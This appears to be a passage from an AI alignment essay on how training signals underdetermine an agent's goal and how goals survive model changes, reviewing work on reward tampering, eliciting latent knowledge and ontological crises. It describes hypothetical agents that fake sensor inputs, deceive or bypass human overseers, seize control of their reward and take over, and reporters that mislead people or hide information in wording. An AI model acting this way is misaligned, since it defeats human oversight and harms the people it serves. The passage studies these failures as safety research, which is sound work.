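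So a better model of human error removes the penalty and leaves the button and the strawberry tied, as perfect labels would. This tie is the more basic form of the underdetermination argument. The choice between the button and the strawberry then depends on the prior, meaning the learning method's simplicity preferences and other built-in tendencies.

### Experiments that favour the button

An AI that notices the ambiguity might run an experiment to find out whether a positive label means "the observer thinks this is a strawberry" or "the button went down". It could press the button while the observer is looking at an empty pedestal. The label would come back positive, which is evidence for the second reading. It could also show the observer a convincing plastic strawberry, and the label would again come back positive. Such experiments interfere with the channel through which people meant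 to tell the AI about strawberries. Adding a third person who watches and presses an override button to reject fakes doesn't remove the problem, because the AI can deceive or bypass that person too.

Arbital describes several ways around this. The AI could describe the possible goals to people, without trying them out, and ask which they meant. It could also stay close to the examples, so that if every strawberry in training came from one supermarket, it would go to that supermarket and buy the same brand. Staying close to the examples excludes the robot with legs, but also a better way of getting strawberries.

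Designers could also forbid any concept that relies on the AI's model of the observer. The Arbital article warns that a more capable AI might still learn the forbidden concept in another form, as a very complicated property of the object on the pedestal that in effect describes what would fool the observer. The article suggests that the problem may still be solvable. For example, designers could let the AI learn the strawberry concept until it works well enough and then forbid the concept from becoming more complex.

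### Three places to put human judgement

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski compares three ways of teaching a goal to a system that learns to build bridges. The simplest is a classifier on observations, which decides whether camera images show a successfully built bridge. A system that plans to satisfy this classifier can play a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. The designers can add negative examples in which someone sets up a television, but they cannot anticipate every trick, and the rest of the system may keep learning after they have fixed the classifier.

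A classifier on the state of the system's world-model does better. The system first learns the world-model by trying to predict well, without any goal. It then learns from labelled examples which states of that model count as a bridge. If it considers a trick that no example covered, it can reject the trick because the predicted state contains no bridge.

This arrangement fails because the people who label the examples are also in the model. The system may learn that "a bridge" means the physical situations that people recorded and labelled as positive examples for this system. That hypothesis is always at least as accurate as the intended one. The designers cannot rule it out with negative examples, because they would need one that people had labelled positive. One commenter feared that such an AI would learn the category "things that make people label them positive" and then produce objects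 designed to overwhelm a human brain, whether or not anyone was alive to see them.

Demski's third arrangement puts people in charge of the hypotheses. The system asks them about made-up cases, including worlds with nobody to label anything. Suppose it describes a stone bridge on an uninhabited island, and the people say that this counts as a bridge. The hypothesis "situations that someone labelled as bridges" gives the wrong answer, since the island has no labeller.

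Imaginary cases therefore rule out the hypothesis about the labelling record. They don't rule out the hypothesis "whatever a person would call a bridge after reading the system's description", which still gives the right answer about the island. It could give the wrong answer if the description left out that the bridge was painted on a rock. The third arrangement therefore works only if the system can describe what its model contains in terms that people understand, without leaving out what matters. Demski admits that this is a large problem of its own.

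### An agent whose range of action widens

Arbital proposes a toy problem to test whether a method of training solves this, and notes that nobody had tried it at the time of writing. Variables $E_1,\ldots,E_n$ describe the environment, and the goal is $E_1=1$, which stands for an apricot on the plate. The agent receives a complicated observation $S$, like a camera image, and a simple reward $R$. During training, the agent can only choose actions from a limited range, for example numbers between 0 and 0.5. Within that range it can affect only $E_1,\ldots,E_m$, and the remaining variables stay at 0. As long as they do, the reward is exactly right:

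$$E_{m+1}=\cdots=E_n=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad R=E_1.$$

Later the agent becomes able to change the remaining variables. Some of their values produce a reward even when $E_1$ is 0, and these are easier to bring about than an apricot on the plate. Arbital predicts that an agent trained by current methods would first learn to get apricots and then to get the reward the easier way.

A good solution has to use the wider range to pursue $E_1$ more effectively, which rules out switching off the agent's learning. The agent must also be able at some point to interfere with everything it senses, for instance by putting a screen in front of the camera. If one part of $S$ always matched $E_1$ no matter what the agent did, an agent that pursued that part would appear to have solved the problem.

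In one approach, the designers widen the range several times and give the agent an extra signal $Q$ whenever it gets the reward by a fake route. They then switch off $Q$, keep widening the range, and see whether the agent has learned in general not to fake the reward. Another approach is to find a method that identifies $E_1$ as a hidden cause of the observations while the agent is still passive, and then makes the agent pursue that cause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, writes in the article that the first approach would be easier to try but might teach the agent to avoid only one kind of interference. He would have more hope for the second kind of agent if somebody else tampered with the reward button.

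The toy problem contains two dangers, and which one applies depends on whether rewards keep changing the agent after the range widens. If they do, even an agent whose goal was to get apricots at the end of training may find the easier route by chance, be rewarded for it and gradually acquire the wrong goal. If rewards no longer change the agent, it will act on the goal it has already acquired, which may be the wrong one because the reward in the narrow range did not determine which goal it learned. Designers must protect the training process to prevent the first danger, but this would not remove the second.

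### Agents that test where their reward comes from

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne turned the point about experiments into a general argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). Cohen explained the argument with a magic box in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The box correctly displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the number, and a program reads it from the image and sends it to the agent as a reward. The box removes the usual difficulty of specifying what people want.

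Even so, two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. The reward may be the number on the box or the number in front of the camera. The agent can test them by putting paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, so the agent rejects the box hypothesis. It now has a reason to keep a high number in front of the camera and to stop people from interfering, since they would switch it off if they caught it doing this. Cohen concludes that such an agent would take over the world if it could.

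The argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not begin by regarding the camera hypothesis as vastly less plausible than the box hypothesis.
4. Testing the hypotheses costs little.
5. The agent has enough possible actions that some plan would give it lasting control of its reward.
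6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents if winning is possible.

An example shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.9 per step, control of the camera would earn 1, and running the test means giving up one step's reward. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1 in 1,000, the test raises its expected reward by 0.0001 for each later step, so the test is worth running if the agent cares about more than roughly 9,000 steps. If the probability is 1 in a billion, the agent has to care about roughly 9 billion steps.

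Cohen therefore accepts that some agents would not run the test. For a chess program, the hypothesis "I get a reward for winning" would be much simpler than the hypothesis that it is on a planet where a computer scores its games. The test would not be worth running for an agent that optimizes only its next few rewards. He has also designed an agent that violates the second assumption, though he thinks ordinary progress in reinforcement learning will lead to agents that satisfy it.

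One of the interviewers asked why the designers could not hold up sheets of paper during training and tell the agent that these rewards do not count. Cohen replied that they would have to tell it through some signal, such as another button. The camera hypothesis would then become "the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which is more complicated, while the box hypothesis would stay the same. He thought it worth studying whether designers could add enough of these complications to make the agent ignore the camera hypothesis.

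### How a signal can shape a goal without becoming its object

A more basic objection is that the agent may not want reward at all, just as the planner Byrnes describes need not. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued this in a post, *Reward is not the optimization target*. The interviewer illustrated the idea with a litter of dogs. If you breed from whichever dog does a task best in each generation, you select dogs for doing the task, though none of them ever receives a treat or knows that anyone is selecting them. Training can likewise use a reward to select or change agents that never represent that reward.

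Cohen gave two replies. The first is that an agent that does much better than people at getting reward in many unfamiliar situations probably does so because it is trying to. The second is that an agent that faces new tasks has to find out what counts as success in each. For example, an agent put in one unfamiliar video game after another must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do, and it can then interfere with that observation.

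The interviewers also raised evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes without making most of them care about it. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and works only on what has happened. Sperm banks have not existed long enough to change human desires, but a computer can use a model of the world to train an agent on situations that have never occurred. His answer explains how training could remove the difference between pursuing a goal and pursuing the reward, but it does not establish that designers would choose to train on imagined situations in which tampering earns the reward.

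An agent can learn what causes its reward from the test with the paper, but the test changes what the agent pursues only if it was already aiming for reward, whatever the source. Suppose two agents run the test, one with the goal of raising the number on the box and the other with the goal of receiving the highest reward. Both learn that the reward depends on what the camera sees. The first agent learns that its reward can be misleading and that it should keep paper away from the camera, while only the second gains a reason to use paper.

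Cohen's point about unfamiliar tasks is harder to answer, because it applies to an agent that does not yet know what its goal is. But such an agent can treat the score as evidence of the goal without making the score the goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) calls a learning process uninfluenceable if the learner's actions cannot manipulate what it concludes about its goal, and compares this to Bayesian updating about a fact that is already settled. The paper contrasts this with an algorithm that is supposed to ask a user for a secret password but has a reason to reveal it, because the algorithm earns a reward when the user enters it correctly. An uninfluenceable learner would gain nothing by faking the score, since the fake would not be evidence of what its designers want.

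This answers the claim that an agent which learns from a signal must end up pursuing it. The designers still have to give the agent the right assumption about how the signal relates to the goal, as Everitt and Hutter did by excluding utility functions that depend on the sensor's condition. If the agent must learn that relation from the same signal, the evidence again fits the cause and the signal equally well as goals.

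### Asking the model what it knows

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask instead whether training could make an AI report what its world-model contains, so that people could judge plans by the predicted facts rather than the predicted images.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and machines. An AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then searches for actions whose predicted videos people judge to be good. Some of these actions may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and people watching the video could not tell. But to predict correctly what the camera will show after such actions, the AI's model must in some sense represent the tampering. The designers therefore add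 a reporter, a part of the system that uses the model's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

Christiano and colleagues train the reporter on questions about scenes simple enough for people to answer correctly, and hope that it will also answer honestly about scenes people do not understand. They find this plausible at first sight, because the model has already inferred what is happening and the reporter only needs to put it into words. They call a reporter that does this a direct translator. For example, if the model stores what is at each position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.

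A human simulator would do as well in training as the direct translator. It predicts what a person would believe after watching the predicted video and gives that as its answer. The two reporters agree on every scene that people understand, so training on correctly labelled examples of those scenes does not favour either one. If people mislabel even one scene, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake. The reporters disagree when a plan fools the camera, and then only the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone. The same ambiguity arose between the strawberry and the observer's judgement, but here it concerns what the AI reports.

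A later contest for ways to favour the direct translator received 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* sorts most of them into families and describes, for each family, a case in which it fails. One proposal relies on the fact that the world usually changes gradually. Suppose a robber makes ten attempts to raise a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera, each faster than the last, and on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives much the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator's answer changes suddenly because the tenth video doesn't show the screen going up. Training could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the model's internal state has hardly changed. But a model might store its knowledge as sentences, in which case inserting the word "not" would be a small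 change to its internal state that represents a large change in the world.

Other proposals favour the reporter that uses fewer of the model's internal variables, since the translator can use just those that represent the diamond, while the simulator needs those for the whole video. This fails if predicting what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer variables than working out what is true. Others reward a reporter for answers that help another AI predict or act. The reporter could then pass on information through small variations in wording, whether or not the answers were true.

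These results show that simplicity is not guaranteed to favour the cause, but not that it usually favours the signal. The Alignment Research Center was looking for a method that works in the worst case, so it rejected a proposal if it found one plausible way it could fail, without estimating how often a real system would fail that way.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a model can represent a truth that its answers do not express. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, usually recovered the correct answer even when the model gave the wrong one, especially in the middle layers. This is encouraging for the direct translator, but the researchers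 knew the correct answers and had planted the errors themselves, whereas in the SmartVault problem the people who train the reporter would be wrong too.

### Normal and abnormal causes of a reading

The methods described so far choose between hypotheses by how well they fit labels. It may be possible to identify the cause of a signal while relying less on labels. A forum post, *Half-baked idea*, considers an AI that watches a room full of animals through a camera. The images of the animals move continuously and have certain sizes and speeds. The post suggests that the AI look for the world-model with the most objects that have these properties, within some limit on complexity. Pixels on the camera's screen have these properties, but so do the animals themselves and many things that never appear on camera, so the AI would reject a model that contains only the screen. A commenter objected that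 the AI might find the same properties in atoms or cells, and that the designers would still have to do most of the work of specifying which objects matter. The post presents the idea as informal and does not specify the complexity limit it needs.

The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* develops a more precise proposal. It uses the Game of Life, in which a glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid. Scientists who don't know the rules have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of time steps. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of time steps, but this happens on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists guess that some object travels from A to B, and they train a model that reproduces the readings.

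The scientists then look in the model for an explanation of why the two readings occur together so often. The explanation is that five cells sometimes form a glider on the diagonal and nothing gets in its way. To decide whether a new pair of readings came from a glider, they check whether those events happened in the model this time. If the sensors fired for some other reason, such as tampering, the usual explanation does not apply, even though the readings are the same.

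Other causes may have contributed to the original readings. The proposal therefore sets a threshold, such as 99.9%, and accepts any explanation that accounts for at least that much of the connection between A and B in the training data. If any of these explanations does not cover a new case, the system flags the case as suspicious. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the connection and another growing pattern, called an acorn, accounts for the rest. An explanation that leaves out acorns still passes the threshold, so the system flags every acorn.

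A strawberry's connected readings include its shape, red colour, seeds and flavour. They normally occur together because of how strawberries grow. A laboratory imitation looks and tastes the same for a different reason, so the proposal rejects it even if the examples include no imitations. It also rejects a perfect copy made atom by atom, because the copying machine, not the plant, explains why the properties occur together. The post's author first took this for a mistake but came to think it was right. A person who asked an AI to take him somewhere would not want it to kill him and create a perfect copy at the destination.

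The proposal offers a way to distinguish the cause from the signal, because real strawberries usually explain the readings, while a fake produces the same readings for a different reason. But it depends on training data with almost no fakes. In the example with 1,000 labels, the observer accepted six plastic strawberries. If her judgement is the reading that the AI has to explain, fakes make up more than 0.1% of the positive examples. An explanation that excludes them could then fall below a 99.9% threshold, and the system might have to count plastic as a normal cause. The scientists would need stricter tests, such as tasting the fruit, to keep fakes out of the data.

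The system may also reject good results that arise in new ways. If a machine the scientists have never seen produces a glider, the usual explanation of how gliders form does not apply, even though a real glider passes both sensors. The Alignment Research Center hopes to solve this by looking for the latest common cause of the two readings. The glider comes later in the causal chain than whatever produced it, so an unusual origin would no longer matter. The system would then accept a strawberry that a robot picked in a field, even though humans picked all the strawberries in training.

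It is not clear that this can work. Every new case has some feature that was rare in training, such as a particular arrangement of distant cells. A contrived explanation that covers only the cases without that feature would still account for almost all the training data, so the system would flag the new case. It would flag every other new case in the same way. The Alignment Research Center suggested that an explanation should not count as excluding a case if it never uses the feature, but had not worked out how to make this precise for explanations of a large neural network.

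## What a goal refers to when the agent's model changes

Suppose training has worked, and a robot plans for the variable in its world-model that its designers call "strawberry" and not for the one they call "button". Its goal is now a function of a latent variable, and someone can still ask what that variable stands for. The argument that nothing settles this has five steps:

1. The agent's goal is a function of latent variables in its world-model.
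2. A latent variable gets its meaning only from its role in the model, which is to help predict observations and other variables.
3. Models with quite different latent variables can predict exactly the same observations.
4. No observation therefore settles what a latent variable stands for.
5. So the goal is about the model, and not about any definite thing outside it.

Step 3 is an old philosophical point, which *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) traces to W. V. O. Quine. It becomes a practical problem when an agent replaces its model with a better one, because the new model may have no variable that obviously matches the one in the old model.

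### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, AI safety researcher John Wentworth asks which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another world-model, correspond to the latent variables in an agent's world-model, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth has in mind an AI trying to help a person, but any agent that changes its model faces the same problem.

He represents the person as an ideal reasoner with a causal model of variables $X$, who picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility, $\mathbb{E}[u(X)\mid do(a)]$. Most of the variables in $X$ are latent, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, and the person's utility depends on them. They can be awkward in three ways:

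- They may match nothing in the world or in a better model. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts.
- The person may never compute them. You can value the happiness of a stranger you will never think about, because to choose between two actions you only need to work out what the actions would change.
- No data may settle them. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video.

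We value the actual state of the world, not our estimates of it. You may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, even if you will never find out. An AI that went by people's estimates could cause great harm. Wentworth imagines one that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People give a low rank to worlds where they notice mass graves, so the AI learns to keep mass killings out of the news.

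An AI that wants to help a person therefore has a problem whichever model it uses. The person's model includes their mistakes about the world, while a better model may lack the variables that their utility depends on. Wentworth calls it a "type error" to speak of values actually being satisfied, since utility takes parts of a model as its input, not parts of the world.

He doesn't conclude that reference always fails. The concept of a tree picks out a pattern that occurs in many places, and an alien with a very different model could still notice that you can learn about other trees by examining one. This weakens step 2. A variable's role in a model is to predict, and it can only keep predicting well if something in the world has the right pattern.

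### Ghosts and depression

Abram Demski thinks that people run several problems together under this name. He separates them roughly as follows:

- People can't evaluate whole worlds, so it is unclear what it would mean to apply their values more accurately.
- Designers want to give an AI the goal of helping people without first writing out everything people want.
- Many utility functions fit the same human behaviour, and a preference for simple ones does not pick out the right one.
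- The AI's model may lack the variables that people's values depend on.
- The AI may tamper with its own feedback, or change people so that they are easier to satisfy.

The missing variables are what matters for reference, and Demski uses the ghosts to show why they are a problem. In the simple case, if there are no ghosts, then no ghost is unhappy and nobody has to do anything. In his harder case, a woman and almost everyone she knows try to keep the ghosts of their ancestors happy, and they use this to explain why people should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives. Then she learns that there are no ghosts. An AI might correctly predict her reaction, but she doesn't trust that reaction herself. She would want to think hard about what a good reaction would be before anyone acted on it.

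One reply is that most of her concerns never depended on ghosts, so she will go on protecting her family as before. That is probably true of most real people. Her goal may also have been unclear. If she lit incense for the ghosts, she may also have done it because her neighbours did or because she liked the smell.

A goal can fail to refer to anything outside the agent without referring to something inside it. A woman who wants to make her ancestors' ghosts happy may stop believing in ghosts. Her wish has no object in the world, but it has not become a wish about her own idea of ghosts. If it had, she could satisfy it by taking a drug that restored her belief, and someone who has just lost such a belief would not normally see the drug as a way to help her ancestors.

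Depression is a less extreme case. People talk about it as one hidden condition that causes many symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce each other. An AI might model those links in detail and have no variable for depression. It should not aim to convince people that depression is gone, and if it used the cruder single-condition model, it would treat patients badly.

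Demski proposes that the AI use a model that people themselves judge to track depression well. People already defer in this way. For example, you might trust a psychiatrist with an outstanding research record to judge how depressed someone is more than you trust yourself. You believe that her estimates match the truth, even where they differ from yours. Your word "depression" can then refer to something that she understands better than you do. This makes the goal about the world as long as people are good at judging whom to trust.

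### Diamonds made of smaller parts

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a goal that looks easy to define. Programmers want an AI to make as much diamond as possible, measured by the number of carbon atoms bound to exactly four other carbon atoms. The programmers know about atoms but not nuclei. In the AI's model, each atom is a basic object with a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bound to. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four type-6 objects.

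The AI then runs experiments that show that atoms are made of smaller parts. Its ontology, the set of objects and properties its model uses to describe the world, is wrong. What happens next depends on which models the AI can consider.

Suppose an agent's utility function counts carbon atoms, which its model represents as type-6 objects. If the agent can adopt nuclear physics, its new model will contain protons, neutrons and electrons but no type-6 objects, so the old utility function will have nothing to count. The common-sense solution is to recognize that type-6 objects were atoms with six protons all along, and to rewrite the function to match. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and says that no candidate formula for it was known at the time of writing.

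The AI may instead be able to consider only universes made of basic atoms. The simplest such universe that fits its data contains an enormous computer that simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the AI's webcam. The AI would then try to make diamonds outside the simulation, and it is not obvious what it would do in our world. The AI resembles the robot whose models left out photographs, except that better evidence makes the AI's problem worse.

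As with that robot, the AI's choices do not show whether it has a wrong model or a different goal. It may wrongly believe that real diamonds consist of basic atoms, or it may care only about diamonds made of basic carbon. An AI that assigns zero probability to universes made of quarks behaves exactly like one that assigns all of them the same utility.

Even successful rebinding involves decisions that the old goal did not settle. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon-12 and forms the same bonds. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* counts any nucleus with six protons as carbon, however many neutrons it has, so a carbon-14 diamond is a diamond. But someone who had never heard of neutrons would not have meant "carbon" to include or exclude carbon-14. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, which becomes a pressing question once we think of minds as made of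 parts, some of which chimpanzees share. The AI could ask its programmers what they meant, but its concept of a programmer may also have been defined in terms of basic atoms.

According to Arbital, such problems will probably arise long before an AI discovers new physics. A learning system will change how it represents diamonds whenever it finds a more efficient way, and each time its utility function has to be connected to diamonds in the new representation.

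### Carrying a utility function into a new model

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc proposed a method for working out what an agent's goal refers to when its model changes. He says an agent faces an "ontological crisis" when it replaces its model with one in which its old goal may not be well defined. He points out that an agent could avoid the crisis by having a goal only about its inputs, because its sensors stay the same when its model changes. He rejects this option because people who build agents want certain changes in the environment, and inputs are only a stand-in for those changes.

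De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Let $T_0$ and $A_0$ belong to the old model and $T_1$ and $A_1$ to the new one. He looks for a map $\phi$ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The agent can then value a new state by translating it into the old model and applying its old utility function.

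He also looks for a map in the other direction, which he writes as $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse. With good maps, each model can simulate the other. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action will do and translate the result back, we should get about what the new model predicts directly. De Blanc measures the mismatch by $D(P\|Q)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and grows as $Q$ gives less probability to what is likely under $P$. He chooses the maps that minimise

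$$\sum_x\Big[D(T_1^x\|\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(T_0^x\|\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})\Big]+D(A_1\|A_0\phi)+D(A_0\|A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

(This follows his description in words. His printed formula has an extra matrix in each of the last two terms.)

A small version of the diamond example shows how it works. An AI controls a chamber that it can press or crush, and a gauge reads "hard" if there is a diamond inside and "soft" if there is not. The old model has two states, empty and diamond, and utility is 0 for empty and 1 for diamond. The new model has three states: empty, carbon-12 diamond and carbon-14 diamond. Pressing an empty chamber makes a carbon-12 diamond, and pressing a diamond of either kind leaves it as it is. Crushing always empties the chamber. The best maps are

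$$\phi=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \phi^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&\tfrac23\\0&\tfrac13\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each column of $\phi$ represents a new state, and both kinds of diamond map to "diamond" in the old model. The only mismatch comes from pressing. The old model does not distinguish the two kinds of diamond, so the reverse map can only assign each a probability. Pressing produces a carbon-12 diamond from two of the three new states and a carbon-14 diamond from the other, so the best probabilities are ⅔ and ⅓. This leaves a mismatch of $2\log_2\tfrac32+\log_2 3$, or about 2.75 bits. The new utilities are 0, 1 and 1, so the method gives carbon-14 diamonds the same utility as carbon-12 diamonds.

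This looks sensible only because we called the last state a carbon-14 diamond. Suppose it is instead a piece of glass that makes the gauge read "hard" and responds to pressing and crushing in the same way. The matrices are unchanged, and de Blanc requires the maps to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the states' labels, so the glass also gets a utility of 1. In the AI's new model, glass and diamond are different things, but the AI still values them equally because its old model had no such distinction. Its goal is about whatever behaved like a diamond when the AI interacted with the chamber. That is something in the world, but it includes fakes that the designers would have rejected.

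De Blanc tested the method on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor and discovers that the corridor has five cells, not four as it believed. His search makes small improvements and can get stuck, but the best of ten runs gave the right-hand cell a utility of 1 and every other cell 0, as one would hope. He notes that translating a state into the other model and back almost recovers it, though the middle cell of the five has only about a 0.28 probability of being translated back to itself.

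The test was easy in that the agent can see when it is at the right-hand end, so a goal about its observations would have carried over just as well. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and possible actions.

### Variables that other models must contain

De Blanc compares two models, both of which can be inspected. Wentworth and Lorell ask whether an agent can be sure that a variable in its model has a counterpart in a model it has never seen. That model could be another agent's, or one the same agent will adopt later.

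They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, and two observable quantities, $X_1$ and $X_2$, which might describe two separate parts of the world. Alice's model has a latent variable $\Lambda^A$ and Bob's has $\Lambda^B$. The theorem rests on two assumptions. Alice and Bob must give the same probability to every combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$, though they may disagree about other things. Each latent variable must also fully explain why $X_1$ and $X_2$ are related, so that they are independent once we know its value:

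$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

This condition is called mediation. A variable is redundant if $X_1$ alone determines its value and $X_2$ alone does too. A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The theorem states that Alice can guarantee that $\Lambda^A$ is a function of $\Lambda^B$, whatever variable Bob uses, if and only if $\Lambda^A$ is a natural latent.

To prove this, first suppose $\Lambda^A$ is redundant. Then $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine its value. Bob's variable must account for everything they share, so it determines Alice's. Conversely, Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his latent variable, since nothing about $X_1$ remains uncertain once we know it. Alice's guarantee must cover this case, so $X_1$ must determine $\Lambda^A$. The same reasoning applies to $X_2$.

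You can work out the temperature of a gas at equilibrium from any reasonably large portion of it, and once you know the temperature, the detailed state of one portion tells you almost nothing about another some distance away. The same is plausibly true of what a stone is made of. You can tell from either half of a diamond that it is diamond, and once you know that, a small flaw in one half may tell you little about the other. If so, a physicist's model that explains what the halves have in common must have some variable from which "diamond" can be recovered, even if the model describes the stone in terms of quarks. An AI that adopted this model could keep its goal by applying its old utility function to the recovered variable.

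The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose two cameras each report correctly 95% of the time whether there is an apricot on a plate, their errors are independent, and the apricot is as likely to be there as not. One reading reduces the uncertainty about the apricot from 1 bit to 0.29 bits. By Wentworth and Lorell's bound, any variable that fully explains the relation between the two cameras then leaves at most twice that uncertainty, or 0.57 bits, which is a weak guarantee. If each camera takes five independent readings, the uncertainty left by one camera falls to 0.007 bits and the bound to 0.014.

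But someone might put photographs of an apricot in front of both cameras. The readings can then agree even when the plate is empty, so the apricot no longer explains everything they share. The variable that does is whether both lenses have an apricot or a picture of one in front of them. The theorem guarantees that this variable can be recovered from other models, but the designers care about the apricot. More generally, an exact natural latent is by definition a function of $X_1$ alone. If $X_1$ is one of the agent's own sensor readings, a goal over the natural latent is also a function of that reading. To get a goal about the apricot, we have to choose observable quantities that belong to the fruit, such as the states of its two halves, and the theorem doesn't give the agent a way to find them.

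Natural latents also do not always exist, and the redundancy condition excludes many of the things Wentworth's earlier article was about. If no data settle whether a stranger is happy, two separate observations do not both reveal her happiness. So the theorem guarantees reference for stable patterns that show up in many places, but not for the rest of what people value.

How much that leaves out is an empirical question. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have identified most of the possible meanings before hearing a word. Separately trained neural networks also seem to develop similar internal representations. Wentworth and Lorell infer that minds in the same environment tend to converge on the same concepts. These observations are decent evidence against the idea that any set of latent variables is as likely as any other, although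 they do not show that the shared concepts are natural latents.

### Valuing what the world computes

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel avoid translation by choosing a different object for the goal. Their theory builds on infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy describes in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) as a way to analyse learning agents whose hypotheses may not include the true environment. Such an agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and prepares for the worst of them.

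In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel consider giving each physical hypothesis its own map from physical states to the things the agent values, much like de Blanc's $\phi$. They reject this because it easily admits strange hypotheses, such as one on which a constant of physics doubles if all the paperclips are red. They propose assigning value to the computations that physical processes carry out rather than to the physical states.

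A computation is realised, roughly, if something in the physical world depends on its result. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives the example of 7 × 9. This computation would not be realised if nobody had ever worked it out, no calculator had computed it and nobody had arranged 63 objects in seven rows of nine, because the physical world would then be the same whatever the answer was.

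The theory formalises this with a set $\Gamma$, each member of which assigns an output to every relevant program. One member, $\gamma$, gives the actual outputs. A subset $\alpha$ of $\Gamma$ contains every member that is compatible with the physical world. A program is realised if all the members of $\alpha$ agree on its output. The bridge transform converts the agent's joint beliefs about programs and physical states into beliefs about $\gamma$ and $\alpha$. The agent's utility depends only on $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, so its domain stays the same when the agent replaces atoms with quantum fields in its description of physical states.

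Kosoy and Appel say that for an agent that wants diamonds, the relevant computations are simulations of the physics used to define diamonds. They work out a similar case in detail, in which an agent wants as many gliders as possible in the Game of Life. The theory also allows utility to depend on states the agent never observes, so the agent's goal can be about the world in a strong sense.

However, it may not be the goal the designers had in mind. In this theory, the location of a computation, whether a brain or a supercomputer, matters only through its effects on other computations. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a diamond would then seem to count as much as a real one, and an AI might fill a computer with simulated diamonds. This may be the right result for minds, but it would not satisfy someone who wanted physical diamonds. Another problem arises if the original definition used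 a false theory. The rules of the Game of Life are exact, but real diamonds do not exactly obey the physics that people believed before they knew about nuclei, so it is not clear that they carry out the computations that this physics describes.

The original theory has another odd consequence, called the monotonicity principle. The bridge transform never rules out that further computations are realised, so realising more of them can't lower the agent's utility. A selfish agent must then regard death as the worst possible outcome and always welcome more copies of itself. People do not seem to be like this, since we can imagine worlds worse than nothing. In a review written about a year later, a co-author of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* called this clash with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

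*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction by changing the bridge transform to keep only the possibilities with as few realised computations as the agent's beliefs allow. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change, but warned that a more detailed description of the same world would no longer always sharpen the agent's beliefs about which computations are realised, which they expected to interfere with learning.

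### Doing without a final description of the world

Most of these proposals look for something that stays the same when the model changes. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski questions whether a rational agent needs a complete description of the world to have preferences about it. He criticises a view he calls reductive utility, which claims that the possibilities an agent has beliefs about are complete physical configurations of the universe, that a utility function gives each of them a number, and that a computer can calculate that number to any desired precision.

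On this view, an agent that wants diamonds needs a utility function that can identify them from a description of quarks, or of whatever physics turns out to be about. Demski prefers a framework developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which the agent assigns probabilities and values directly to events, such as "there is a diamond in the chamber". The agent can combine events with "and", "or" and "not", but the framework does not assume that events are built from complete worlds, and any event may be divisible into more specific ones. Tables and quarks have the same standing, because the agent infers both from experience.

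The agent's values still have to fit together. If events $A$ and $B$ cannot both happen, then

$$V(A\text{ or }B)=\frac{P(A)\,V(A)+P(B)\,V(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}.$$

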